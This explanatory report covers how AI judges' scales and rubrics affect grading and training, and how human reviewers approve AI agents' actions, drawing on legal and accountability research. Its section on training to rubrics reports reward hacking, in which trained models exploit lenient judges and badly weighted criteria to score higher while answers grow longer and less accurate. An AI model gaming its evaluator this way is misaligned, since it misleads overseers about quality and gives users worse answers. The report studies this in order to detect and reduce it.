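Gondara and colleagues measured how much of each scale the judges used by calculating its number of **effective levels**. One version is 1 divided by the chance that two randomly chosen answers get the same score. If a judge uses four scores equally often, that chance is one in four, so the scale has four effective levels. If the judge gives half of the answers 85, a quarter 75 and a quarter 45, the chance is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375, so the scale has about 2.7 effective levels.

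The ranges in the table cover the three judges. The last column shows how often the chosen answer was one that GPT-4, an older model, had rated highest for that prompt. Choosing at random would have picked such an answer 36% of the time.

| Format | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score | Choice matched a GPT-4 favourite |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accept or reject | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
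| 1 to 5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0 to 100 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |
| Comparison with one answer | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% | 40–53% |
| Tournament | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% | 38–54% |

With accept-or-reject verdicts, most selections were random picks among the answers tied for the top score. The verdicts still removed weaker answers, so the selections did better than picking at random from all the answers.

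The 0 to 100 scale has 101 possible scores, but each judge used only 33 to 37 of them, mostly multiples of five. DeepSeek gave one of four scores (85, 75, 45 or 65) 70% of the time. By a second measure of effective levels, which gives more weight to rarely used scores, the scale had 9 to 12 levels. By either measure, it had two to three times as many effective levels as the 1 to 5 scale, although it has about twenty times as many possible scores.

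The format explained 97% of the variation in how often scores tied, and the choice of judge explained less than 0.5%. Some of this is arithmetic, since a scale with only two answers must produce ties at least half the time. But the judges also used similar amounts of each scale. All three used most of the capacity of the two short scales and no more than a tenth of the longest one.

Fewer ties didn't guarantee better choices. The tournament had the fewest, but its results depended on the order in which the answers appeared. When there were four answers, DeepSeek chose the last one 45% of the time and Nemotron chose the first one 68% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if order had no effect. The judges could also declare a tie in these comparisons. When Gondara and colleagues had them compare an answer with itself, Qwen and DeepSeek did so at least 95% of the time, but Nemotron did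 so only 42% of the time. An AI judge may thus fail to choose a middle option even when it is the only sensible answer.

The researchers then tested whether the format affected the models trained on the selected answers. They used DeepSeek's scores to pick the best answer to each prompt, kept the top 10%, 25% or 50% of those, and trained small models on each selection. They trained 66 models in total, including some trained on random answers, the longest answers or the whole pool. Four other AI judges compared the models' responses to 300 new prompts with highly rated reference answers.

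Models trained on selected answers often beat models trained on random ones. At the 50% level, for example, models trained on answers chosen with the 1 to 5 scale won on about 5 to 11 more prompts in every 100 than models trained on random answers. But the experiment did not show that any format was better than another, even though the answers chosen with each format were mostly different. At the 10% level, the selections from two formats shared on average only 2% of their combined answers. Many different selections from this pool seem to have been good enough to train on.

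This doesn't prove that the formats are equally good. Accept or reject did worse than the 1 to 5 scale in all 12 comparisons and worse than the 0 to 100 scale in 11 of 12. But those comparisons aren't independent, because the four judges marked the same trained models. Most of the differences were also too small for the experiment to confirm, since it could reliably detect only differences of about three to five prompts in 100. The quality scores came from GPT-4, not people, so they don't show which format people would have agreed with most.

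### Ten AI judges and four scales

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared AI judges with people. Ten models rated about 500 sentences for positive or negative feeling and another 521 for toxicity, meaning how offensive or hateful they were. Between 10 and 15 people had already rated each sentence from 1 to 7. The models used four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1, and 0 to 100), with three levels of detail in their instructions. The researchers converted all the scores to the 1 to 7 scale.

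The judges' overall bias averaged only 0.11 points, but changing the scale alone could move a judge's measured bias by up to 0.93 points, more than 15% of the range. Most of this shift came from the −3 to 3 scale for toxicity. A judge that finds a sentence harmless should give it −3, which converts to 1 on the 1 to 7 scale. It may instead write 0 because zero suggests "neutral", and 0 converts to 4, the middle of the scale. Switching among the other scales moved the toxicity judges' bias by only 0.07 points on average. More detailed instructions also reduced the problem.

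In this case the answers' labels mattered more than their number, since −3 to 3 and 1 to 7 both have seven answers. Similarly, if Lee has to rate a merge's risk from −3 to 3 on her form, she might use 0 for "no risk" when the designer meant "moderate risk". A scale for something that can be absent should start at zero or have a description of each point.

The second task allowed only two answers. Each judge saw one of 600 difficult questions, the correct answer and another model's answer, then said whether the model's answer was right. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and hardly changed with the instructions, but the type of error did. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false approvals. It was 81.3% with brief instructions and 52.4% with the longest ones. A judge that is right 96.5% of the time makes 21 errors in 600. At 81.3% leniency, about 17 of those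 errors are false approvals, roughly one and a half times the 11 at 52.4% leniency. The remaining errors, about 4 and 10 respectively, are false rejections.

The accuracy figure is probably too high. When at least 90% of the judges' designs agreed on an item, the researchers took that verdict as correct, so an error that nearly all the judges made would count as correct. All 60 designs agreed on 429 of the 600 items. On the remaining 171, the same 21 errors give an average accuracy of about 88%.

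Changing the model also changed leniency, by 23 percentage points on average and by up to 56. On the 124 items where nearly all the designs agreed, every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false approval, while every error by GPT-5.5 was a false rejection. Another Gemini model had written the answers, so Gemini 3.7 Flash's false approvals may partly reflect a bias toward answers from the same model family.

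### What the format controls and what the model controls

These two experiments seem to disagree about whether the format or the model matters more because they measured different things. Gondara and colleagues' strongest result is about how scores spread over a scale, which the allowed answers limit directly. For example, a judge with only two possible answers can't give four plans four different scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared scores with human ratings, and agreement with those ratings depends on how the judge interprets the text. A model that mistakes sarcasm for abuse will probably do so on any scale. In their rating tasks, changing the model reversed the direction of bias in 83% of comparisons, while changing the scale did so in about half or fewer.

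Both patterns have exceptions. On average, the scale affected the size of the toxicity bias more than the model did, because of the misleading zero. In Gondara and colleagues' experiment, the choice of judge explained 22–50% of the variation in agreement with GPT-4, depending on the measure, but almost entirely because Nemotron was much weaker than DeepSeek and Qwen. With Nemotron excluded, the format explained at least 99% of the variation. The choice of model probably matters most when the alternatives differ widely in ability or have opposite biases.

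The scale can change which model looks best. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test of positive and negative feeling, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three of ten models on the seven-point scales, but between eighth and tenth when scoring from 0 to 100. A company that picks an AI judge using one scale should test it again before using another. Combining three models is a more reliable safeguard than picking the single best one, and it reduced the average bias by more than a third.

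### How long a scale should be

Three answers may be too few for grading. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) had seven models rate conversations for naturalness, coherence and engagement on three-, five- and seven-point scales. They estimated the share of the variation in scores that reflected differences between the conversations rather than measurement error. That share ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 on the three-point scale and from 0.90 to 0.95 on the five-point scale. The seven-point scale brought no consistent further improvement, with a range of 0.81 to 0.97. Because this measures how consistently a judge separates items, a judge could score well on it and still disagree with people.

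In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The students' average scores agreed most with the models' average scores on the 0 to 5 scale and least on the 0 to 10 scale, although the best scale varied between tasks. The raters could use fractions on every scale, so the shortest one didn't force them to be less precise. The range of numbers itself seems to have changed how people and models scored.

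Vaugrante and Hagendorff found instead that models' ratings matched people's slightly better on the 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 scales than on the two seven-point scales. Differences in method may explain the conflicting results. Their human raters used only the 1 to 7 scale, whereas Li and colleagues' students changed scales along with the models. One of the two seven-point scales was also the troublesome −3 to 3 scale, which would make short scales look worse.

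Together, these results suggest starting with a scale of about five clearly described points when an AI judge must grade, and using a longer scale if ties cause trouble. They give little reason to expect much benefit from the extra precision of a 0 to 100 scale. They don't show how many points suit a human reviewer of AI actions, who may tire of choosing between fine grades or use them inconsistently.

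### Gates and rankings

The right set of answers depends on how they will be used. In a **gate**, each request goes ahead or stops, regardless of what happens to the others. Lee's decision on a single merge is a gate, and two answers are enough if the form makes the standard clear. All 150 approved requests can have the same answer because nobody has to choose between them. Letting her escalate a request would add a third answer, which is worth doing only if someone competent is available to handle it.

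A graded score in a gate lets the company move the cut-off later without another review, but this control is less precise than it looks. If an AI judge gives a large share of requests exactly 85, raising the cut-off from 85 to 86 stops all of them, while raising it from 86 to 89 may change almost nothing. The company should look at how the scores cluster before it chooses a cut-off.

A **ranking** needs finer answers, because someone must choose among items that are all acceptable or all suspicious. Suppose an AI judge flags 60 of the day's 200 requests as risky, including all 10 harmful ones, but Lee has time to examine only 20. If the judge only flags requests, the software must choose 20 of the 60 at random, and she will see 3.3 of the harmful ones on average. If the judge also gives graded scores and most of the harmful requests score near the top, she will see most of them.

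To rank items, Gondara and colleagues recommend scoring them from 1 to 5 or 0 to 100 rather than accepting or rejecting them. If the judge compares items directly, they advise showing each pair in both orders. Software can also rank items from a yes-or-no question by reading the probability that the AI judge assigns to "yes", which can differ between two accepted plans (0.97 and 0.62, for example). Gondara and colleagues' judges gave only their most likely answer, so the number of ties they found applies to verdicts read that way.

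Some decisions need a yes-or-no check followed by a ranking. If an agent offers four plans for the database, the software can first remove any plan without a backup, however good it is otherwise, and then rank the rest.

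## Itemised criteria in AI judging

An AI judge with a list of criteria works much like a jury with a special verdict form, except that software takes the place of the trial judge. Developers use such lists to test AI models and, increasingly, to train them. Several experiments have therefore changed one part of the AI judge's form at a time. Such experiments are rare in research on people who approve the actions of AI agents.

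### From a list to a score

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about his 74-year-old father, who takes warfarin and hit his head an hour ago but feels fine. Warfarin slows clotting, so even a minor blow can cause dangerous bleeding in the brain. Answers A and B both explain this risk, but A lists warning signs to watch for at home, while B says to take the father to hospital now.

First, someone writes the criteria and gives each a weight, which is negative for a fault. The judge then receives the question, one answer and one criterion, and returns "true" or "false". It repeats this for every criterion:

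| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Says to take him to hospital now | 10 | True | True |
| Explains that warfarin makes bleeding more likely | 4 | True | True |
| Lists warning signs such as vomiting or confusion | 4 | True | False |
| Recommends ibuprofen or aspirin for the pain | −8 | False | False |

The judge has made one mistake. Answer A never mentions going to hospital, but the judge has treated that advice as implied because the answer's warnings sound urgent.

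Next, software combines the verdicts, usually with a weighted sum. Here the sum is divided by the total of the positive weights, which is 18, so Answer A scores 18 ÷ 18 = 1.00 and Answer B scores 14 ÷ 18 = 0.78. With the correct verdict, Answer A would have scored 8 ÷ 18 = 0.44.

Finally, the score is used to select an answer or train a model. If it is used to select, the software shows the man the dangerous answer, because the mistake gave that answer the higher score. If it is used to train, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes it more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average. If all the answers tie, that question doesn't change the model.

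The judge's instructions also have to make clear that "true" on the last criterion means the answer has the fault, so a good answer should get "false". Zhang and colleagues told their judges this, and also that an answer needn't include every example after "such as". An answer that mentions only confusion would therefore meet the third criterion.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) applies this method to 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 doctors across 60 countries helped develop it. Doctors wrote the criteria for each conversation, and an AI judge, GPT-4.1, checks a model's answers against them.

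Doctors also marked answers themselves to test the AI judge. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, covering 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Usually two doctors marked each case, and the doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

GPT-4.1 agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other. Its macro F1, which averages performance on met and unmet criteria and has a maximum of 1, was 0.709. Doctors marked 77% of criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. HealthBench groups its conversations into seven themes, and *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 matched or beat the average doctor's agreement in five of them.

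The doctors rarely disagreed about clearly good answers and disagreed most often about borderline ones. Missing context or an ambiguous question multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Supplying the missing facts might therefore reduce disagreement, but only slightly, because missing context and ambiguity explained about 3% of the variation.

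### Three changes to the judge's form

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an AI judge's format affects the accuracy of its verdicts and the quality of models trained with it. In the usual format, the judge takes one criterion at a time, writes a short critique, then answers true or false. The researchers changed these features one at a time.

They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical or scientific questions. Either a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, or a larger one, GPT-OSS-20B, scored the answers during training. (The numbers before "B" give each model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.) A still larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained models on two tests per subject. This gave 16 comparisons for each change, plus eight settings in which to check the judges' accuracy:

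| Change to the usual form | Effect on the trained models | Effect on the judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 | Better in 10 of 16 comparisons | Depended on the judge |
| All criteria in one call | Better in 6 of 16 | Lower in 7 of 8 settings |
| Verdict before critique | Best of three forms, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 | Highest of three forms in 5 of 8 |

The advantage of ratings came almost entirely from the larger judge. Training with ratings produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons with that judge, but in only three of eight with the small one. The evidence for ratings is suggestive at best, because ten or more wins out of 16 would happen by chance about 23% of the time even if the comparisons were independent, and the largest gain was 3.2 points out of 100.

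The larger judge was also less accurate with ratings in all four of its settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ratings still helped because they produced fewer ties, which gave the models more to learn from. But the two accuracy figures aren't quite comparable, because a rating of 8 against a reference of 7 counts as 90% right, while a true/false verdict can't be partly right. The same scoring makes ratings look more stable when the judge repeats its work, because a one-point change lowers the score much less than a switch from true to false.

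Judging the whole list of criteria in one call saves time and money, but it made the small judge more permissive at every position on the list, especially for early and middle items. The larger judge changed much less.

A second experiment found the same problem using human ratings. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, had GPT-4o check whether answers followed instructions. Its agreement with experts, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.464 when it judged each criterion separately and 0.167 when it judged them together. Its joint judgements were heavily skewed towards "yes". This result and Sunkavalli's finding that separate questions halved the halo effect in essay marking are good evidence for separate judging where accuracy matters. The effect on training is less certain. When Zhang and colleagues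 repeated their test with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, each method did better in two of four comparisons.

Giving the verdict before the critique helped most with the small judge, where it produced the best model, or tied for best, in all eight comparisons. With the larger judge it did so in four of eight. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it to the wrong verdict.

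That could explain why verdict-first beat critique-first, but not why it also usually beat a verdict with no critique. A language model writes its output in order, so a later critique can't change an earlier verdict. The instruction to justify the verdict may have influenced the verdict itself, or the difference may be partly due to chance.

Judges were also more lenient when they gave the verdict before the critique. They correctly passed more criteria than when they wrote the critique first, but they also wrongly passed more. A company that uses a judge to stop harmful requests might reject the verdict-first form, even if it trains better models, because false approvals would harm the company more than false rejections.

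The researchers also used judges without further training. A judge read the full list of criteria and gave each of several answers one score from 0 to 100, and the software kept the highest-scoring answer. Choosing from four answers raised the final grade by 7.8 points on average, and choosing from 40 raised it by 17.2. One round of feedback and revision helped in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Scoring unfinished answers was less reliable, and on science questions one model did worse with it than with no judge. The final grader used the same criteria as the judges, so the gains show that answers did better on those criteria, which may not mean they were better answers.

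### What the reference labels can show

Zhang and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy by how closely their verdicts agreed with those of three stronger AI models, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, rather than those of doctors or scientists. The reference was the three models' majority answer for true/false verdicts and their average for ratings.

When judging a single criterion, strong models can agree with experts about as closely as experts agree with each other. *PRBench* (2025) measured this on 101 professional tasks using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Kappa was 0.605 between GPT-4.1 and the experts, and 0.589 among the experts themselves. However, in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three AI judges were consistently stricter than human experts about whether an answer met a criterion.

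A majority vote can't remove an error that all three models share. Rao and Callison-Burch found such errors in essay marking, where human raters knew conventions that the written criteria didn't explain. On these points, Jev and all the language models they tested differed from the human ratings in the same direction, as did another judge, the Decider, in four of seven comparisons. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying criteria made AI judges agree more with each other but not with people.

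Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-OSS-120B to help set the reference labels, check whether critiques supported verdicts, and grade the trained models. It belongs to the same family as the larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, so shared tendencies could have made that judge look better. This matters less when comparing two forms used by the same judge, unless one form brings out those tendencies more.

### Criteria that are missing or overlap

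A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still prefer the worse answer if the list omits something important. Suppose the list for the head injury had no criterion about hospital. Answer A would score 8 out of 8 and Answer B 4 out of 8.

One common method has the judge split an answer into separate claims and check each against a trusted reference. If every claim is true, the judge finds no fault and may never notice what the answer leaves out. Xinran Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested this method on questions with several correct answers. Checking the answer's claims was 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points less accurate than making one overall judgment. Splitting the *reference* into claims and checking that the answer covered each one was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than the overall judgment.

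The incomplete answers in that test contained exactly half of the reference, so the result depends on a strict standard of completeness. When Zhang labelled 60 cases by hand using a more lenient standard, checking claims did slightly better than the overall judgment. It also did at least as well on common misconceptions, where the risk is a false statement rather than a missing one.

Accuracy also depends on who writes the criteria. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), AI judges were asked to choose the better of two answers in 1,147 pairs. They were 27 percentage points more accurate with criteria written by people than with criteria the models wrote themselves. The models often missed unstated requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. Ordinary judges without criteria were right only 40–47% of the time, worse than guessing, but the researchers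 had deliberately chosen misleading pairs, in which the worse answer was often longer or better formatted. The results are therefore better evidence about who should write the criteria than about whether to use them.

Overlap causes a different problem because it counts the same merit more than once. Suppose someone splits the criterion on warning signs into three, for vomiting, confusion and a worsening headache, and gives each a weight of 4. The positive weights now total 26. With correct verdicts, Answer A scores 16 ÷ 26 = 0.62 if it names all three signs, while Answer B, which was well ahead before the split, scores 14 ÷ 26 = 0.54. RubricBench's reviewers removed overlapping criteria for this kind of reason, but they didn't measure how much difference it made.

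### Training to the list

Training makes these faults more serious because a model can learn to exploit them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes cases where the judge credits criteria that an answer doesn't meet from cases where the list itself rewards the wrong things.

To study the judge's errors, researchers trained models with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then checked the criteria that each trained model had begun to pass. With the weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

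The judges wrongly credited criteria in three ways, each about equally common. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, assumed something that wasn't in the answer, as with Answer A and the hospital, or accepted a related point in place of the exact one. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the other.

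Using a stronger judge didn't correct the problems with the list of criteria. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three leading models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the criteria, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a 7-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

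The weighting of the criteria may explain the decline. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The researchers didn't retrain the models with a different balance, so they haven't shown that the weighting caused the decline.

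*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the problem mainly to the weighted sum. Both explanations could be right, since a missing penalty does more harm when easy points can make up for a serious failure. The paper's proposed remedy addresses both problems. It groups criteria that must all pass and gives each group a "failure clause", such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. This raised the medical model's score on doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without lowering its score on the list, though the untrained model still did better on the doctors' criteria.

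Another remedy is to penalise long answers. HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, deducts about 2.9 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000, according to the figures in *MDIA* (2026). A similar adjustment can change which model looks best. In *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), a medical model beat GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 on HealthBench's harder questions before the adjustment but fell behind both after it. Its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6-sol.

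But a length penalty can become another target. MDIA's developers gave their medical question-answering system a target length, which cut its average answer from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. Shorter answers aren't necessarily better. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, shortening the trained model's answers by 42% left its score on the doctors' criteria unchanged.

Developers can also check during training whether the model is exploiting its judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used a second, stronger judge to grade the same answers every 20 training steps. A growing gap between the two scores would show that the model was exploiting the first judge. But if both judges use the same flawed list, they may agree while the answers get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest adding a judge that never sees the list.

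### Itemised criteria or one overall judgment?

Comparisons with human ratings don't consistently favour lists. Huynh and colleagues tested both forms on instruction-following and three sets of student essays. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with people, with a range where there were several essay criteria:

| Task | One overall score | Criteria judged separately | Criteria judged together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
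| Following instructions | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.167 |
| Essays, set 1 | 0.437 | 0.362–0.497 | 0.388–0.464 |
| Essays, set 4 | 0.695 | 0.627–0.673 | 0.595–0.696 |
| Essays, set 6 | 0.629 | 0.524–0.610 | 0.510–0.652 |

The overall score did best on instructions and did at least as well as separate criteria on two of the essay sets. Separate criteria usually did better on set 1, which had the most complicated overall instructions, so splitting a judgment may help most when the original question covers too much at once. However, the researchers compared the judge's overall scores with people's overall scores and its itemised scores with people's itemised scores, so the results measure how closely the judge matched people on each form, not which form came closer to the truth.

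Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested checklists with eight AI judges in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* When the judges chose between two answers, six of the eight did worst without a checklist. Using a checklist only when a judge's repeated verdicts disagreed made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 tests on pairs of answers, but in none of the 48 tests where judges scored single answers.

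In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) report that itemised grading of medical answers matched two doctors' marks more closely than an AI judge's overall score did. The check covered only 50 cases, and the doctors used the same criteria as the itemised judge, which may have favoured it.

The strongest result against lists comes from human judges. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers assessed AI-written legal documents for 30 tasks. The researchers had produced the documents at three intended levels of quality, so they knew how the documents should rank. Lawyers either scored a document against a list or chose the better of two. The choices matched the intended ranking much more closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for the list scores (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). Choosing also took less than half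 the time, and the same pattern held for AI judges.

The gap is smaller for single judgments. A lawyer's choice between two documents matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for itemised scores and 50% for guessing. Combining about 17 choices per task for each pair of quality levels turned this modest advantage into a reliable ranking, but one reviewer working alone would gain much less.

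Choosing the better of two documents also doesn't establish that either is acceptable, so Dana Lee would still need to check each requirement that could stop a merge. She could give an overall judgment before opening the list, and the software could ask her to explain any conflict between the two. If she ticked every item but her overall judgment was "no", the list might be missing a danger. The AI experiments make this approach worth testing, but none tried it with people approving an agent's actions.

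## Required reasons

A company that wants Dana Lee to give reasons for her decisions has to decide when she writes them and which decisions need them. She might have to write her reasons before she chooses or afterward. The software might also require reasons only when she rejects a request, so that approving takes a single click.

According to Katz and Zamir (2025) in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, courts expect that writing reasons will make judges think more carefully, and that having to answer for those reasons will keep them closer to the law. Writing and accountability can occur separately. For example, Lee could write reasons that nobody reads, or write nothing but know that her manager will question her later.

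### Reasons before and after the decision

The best evidence for writing reasons before deciding comes from experiments on serving judges in China. In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) exposed some of the judges to material that gave them negative feelings towards a defendant. Those feelings had significantly less influence on judges who had to write their reasons before deciding than on judges who went straight to the decision.

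But in a second experiment, a compulsory period of deliberation reduced the bias by a similar amount, so the writing itself may not have caused the reduction. If the time to think was mainly responsible, Lee's company could disable the approve button for a minute instead of adding a text box. Lee has 200 requests a day, though, and may just open another window while she waits, whereas a judge still has the case to think about. A text box would at least make Lee write something about the request.

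In Liu's third experiment, judges delegated the writing, much as some judges have clerks draft their opinions, and this reinforced the bias. Software that drafts a reviewer's reasons for her could have a similar effect. If the agent that proposes the merge also supplies a paragraph on why merging the records is safe, Lee may sign it without thinking through the decision, which the box was meant to make her do. Liu studied judges and human drafters, so the effect of AI drafts remains a guess.

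The evidence against reasons written *afterwards* is less direct. *Diverging Decisions?* cites Liu for the claim that they don't reduce the influence of emotion, but the abstract of Liu's article mentions no group that wrote its reasons after deciding. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) gives another reason for doubt. It also tested serving Chinese judges, and found that those influenced by something they should have ignored may use a range of legal techniques to justify the result. Their written reasons can then look sound while leaving out what affected the decision, and Lee could write reasons like that without meaning to.

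Even reasons written before a decision may come too late, because people often lean one way long before they decide. Burd and colleagues describe a 2001 study in which Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo found that mock jurors bent new evidence to fit the verdict they already favoured. They did this despite warnings, and did it more when they were more confident in that verdict. A reviewer who sees "recommended: approve" at the top of the screen may lean towards approval before she reads anything else, so she would have to write her reasons before seeing the recommendation.

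Other tests of timing are inconclusive. Reasons had no clear effect in the 2025 jury experiment, which used a case that stirred little emotion, and the order of critique and verdict in AI judges reflects how those models generate text. Liu's result therefore supports writing reasons first where feelings about a person might distort a judgment. It is much weaker evidence about dull, repetitive approvals, where inattention is the more likely problem.

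### Reasons for every finding in Spain

Spain has the most developed rules on reasons from lay decision-makers. In criminal jury trials, the judge gives the jurors a list of yes-or-no questions about the facts, the charges and possible defences. The jurors discuss and vote on each question, and also vote on guilt. For each fact, they name the evidence they relied on and give the brief explanation the law requires.

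If Tom Reed's trial for punching Carl Voss took place in Spain, one item for the jury to decide might be whether Reed believed Voss was reaching for a knife. Spain's jury law of 1995 requires the votes of five of the nine jurors to find a fact that favours the accused, and seven to find a fact against him. The jury would have to explain whether it accepted or rejected Reed's claim, and why. It might record, for example, that it found his belief proved because two witnesses heard him shout a warning.

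The official record of a Spanish jury's verdict lists the proved facts, the facts not proved and the decision on guilt before the evidence and reasons. On paper, then, jurors explain findings they have already made. They may well go over those reasons while they discuss each question, in which case the order of the record matters less than it seems. No experiment has compared Spanish juries with and without the duty to explain.

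The duty to give reasons covers both answers, but one may be harder to explain than the other. Jurors who believe a witness can name that witness, but it is harder for jurors who are merely unconvinced to say what was missing. Lee would have the opposite difficulty if she had to explain every answer, because "nothing looked wrong" will do for almost any approval, while a rejection needs a specific fault.

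### Answering to someone

Research on accountability suggests that it matters as much when people learn they will have to give reasons as when they give them. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, people read evidence from a murder case in different orders. Those who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first, and so did those who learned only after reading that they would have to justify it. People who knew before they started reading didn't show this bias.

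Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this and many other experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully and self-critically only under fairly narrow conditions. People must know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain themselves, because once they have committed to a position, they tend to defend it instead of re-examining it. They also shouldn't know what their audience thinks, because they tend to move towards its view. The audience should be well informed and interested in accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about how people decided than about which result they reached.

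An approval form can easily fail to meet these conditions. If Lee's manager bought the agent and wants it to succeed, Lee knows which answer her manager would like. If a box asking for reasons appears only after she clicks reject, she learns that she must explain herself after she has already committed to an answer, though after a few days of using the form she will expect it.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces the errors people make when using automated advice. Students carried out a simulated flight task with a computer aid that was usually right but sometimes missed a problem or gave a wrong instruction. The researchers told some students that they would have to justify either their overall performance or one part of it. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy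 of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as speed of response, didn't bring the same benefit.

This is closer to AI oversight than any of the experiments on judges, but the participants were students in a short simulation. In an earlier study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling professional airline pilots that they were accountable made no detectable difference, although pilots who already felt more accountable made fewer errors. Professionals may assume that they are answerable whatever an experimenter tells them, in which case a new rule would add little. Lee's case is probably in between, because she is doing her job but may not feel that approving an agent's requests is an important part of it.

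### A reason for "reject" but not for "accept"

A **one-sided reason rule** makes people explain one answer but not the other. It makes them answerable for choosing that answer rather than for being accurate, as in the flight experiment.

The UK Home Office, which oversees immigration, has used such a rule in a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The tool applies fixed rules to official records and recommends people for actions such as steps towards removal from the country. The caseworker's position resembles Lee's, because software proposes an action and a person accepts or rejects it, although IPIC doesn't use machine learning. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) lists IPIC among the tools that the UK immigration system is trialling or using.

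Most of what outsiders know about the form comes from training manuals that the campaign group Privacy International obtained through freedom of information requests. Privacy International (2025) described them in a complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. IPIC has several modules for different kinds of case. In the one that prepares people for removal, the three possible answers come with different duties:

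| Answer | Explanation | Time to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | None | 5 days |
| Reject | A reason from a menu, with an optional text box | 20 days |
| Put on hold | A reason from a menu, such as escalation to a manager | Until the caseworker accepts or rejects |

Acceptance is thus the only answer that needs no explanation. According to the manuals, the requirement is meant to find faults in the tool's rules or data, which is a sensible purpose. A rejection is in effect an error report, and a report without details is of little use. But the department learns nothing this way about wrong recommendations that caseworkers accept, and those are the errors most likely to hurt someone.

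Privacy International calls these features "design nudges" towards acceptance and includes the different time limits among them. That part of the argument is less convincing, because having twenty days to reverse a rejection but only five to withdraw an acceptance could make rejecting feel safer. The stronger objection to the limits is that a mistaken acceptance may lead to enforcement action against someone, yet caseworkers have less time to correct it.

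In another module, which passes cases to other government agencies, managers check a sample of both accepted and rejected cases. This discourages careless acceptances, because they might be discovered. But the manual also tells managers to notify the team behind the rules if "too many cases have been rejected", without giving a clear threshold. A high rejection rate may well mean that a rule is faulty, but caseworkers who know about the instruction could still take it as a hint about which answer the department prefers. Lerner and Tetlock found that this kind of knowledge makes people conform.

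The year before, in a dispute over the release of these documents, the Home Office had said that a member of staff considers each recommendation, according to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024). The department also said that it has no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject, that it encourages them to reject unsuitable ones, and that an accepted action doesn't happen until staff enter it in the main casework system.

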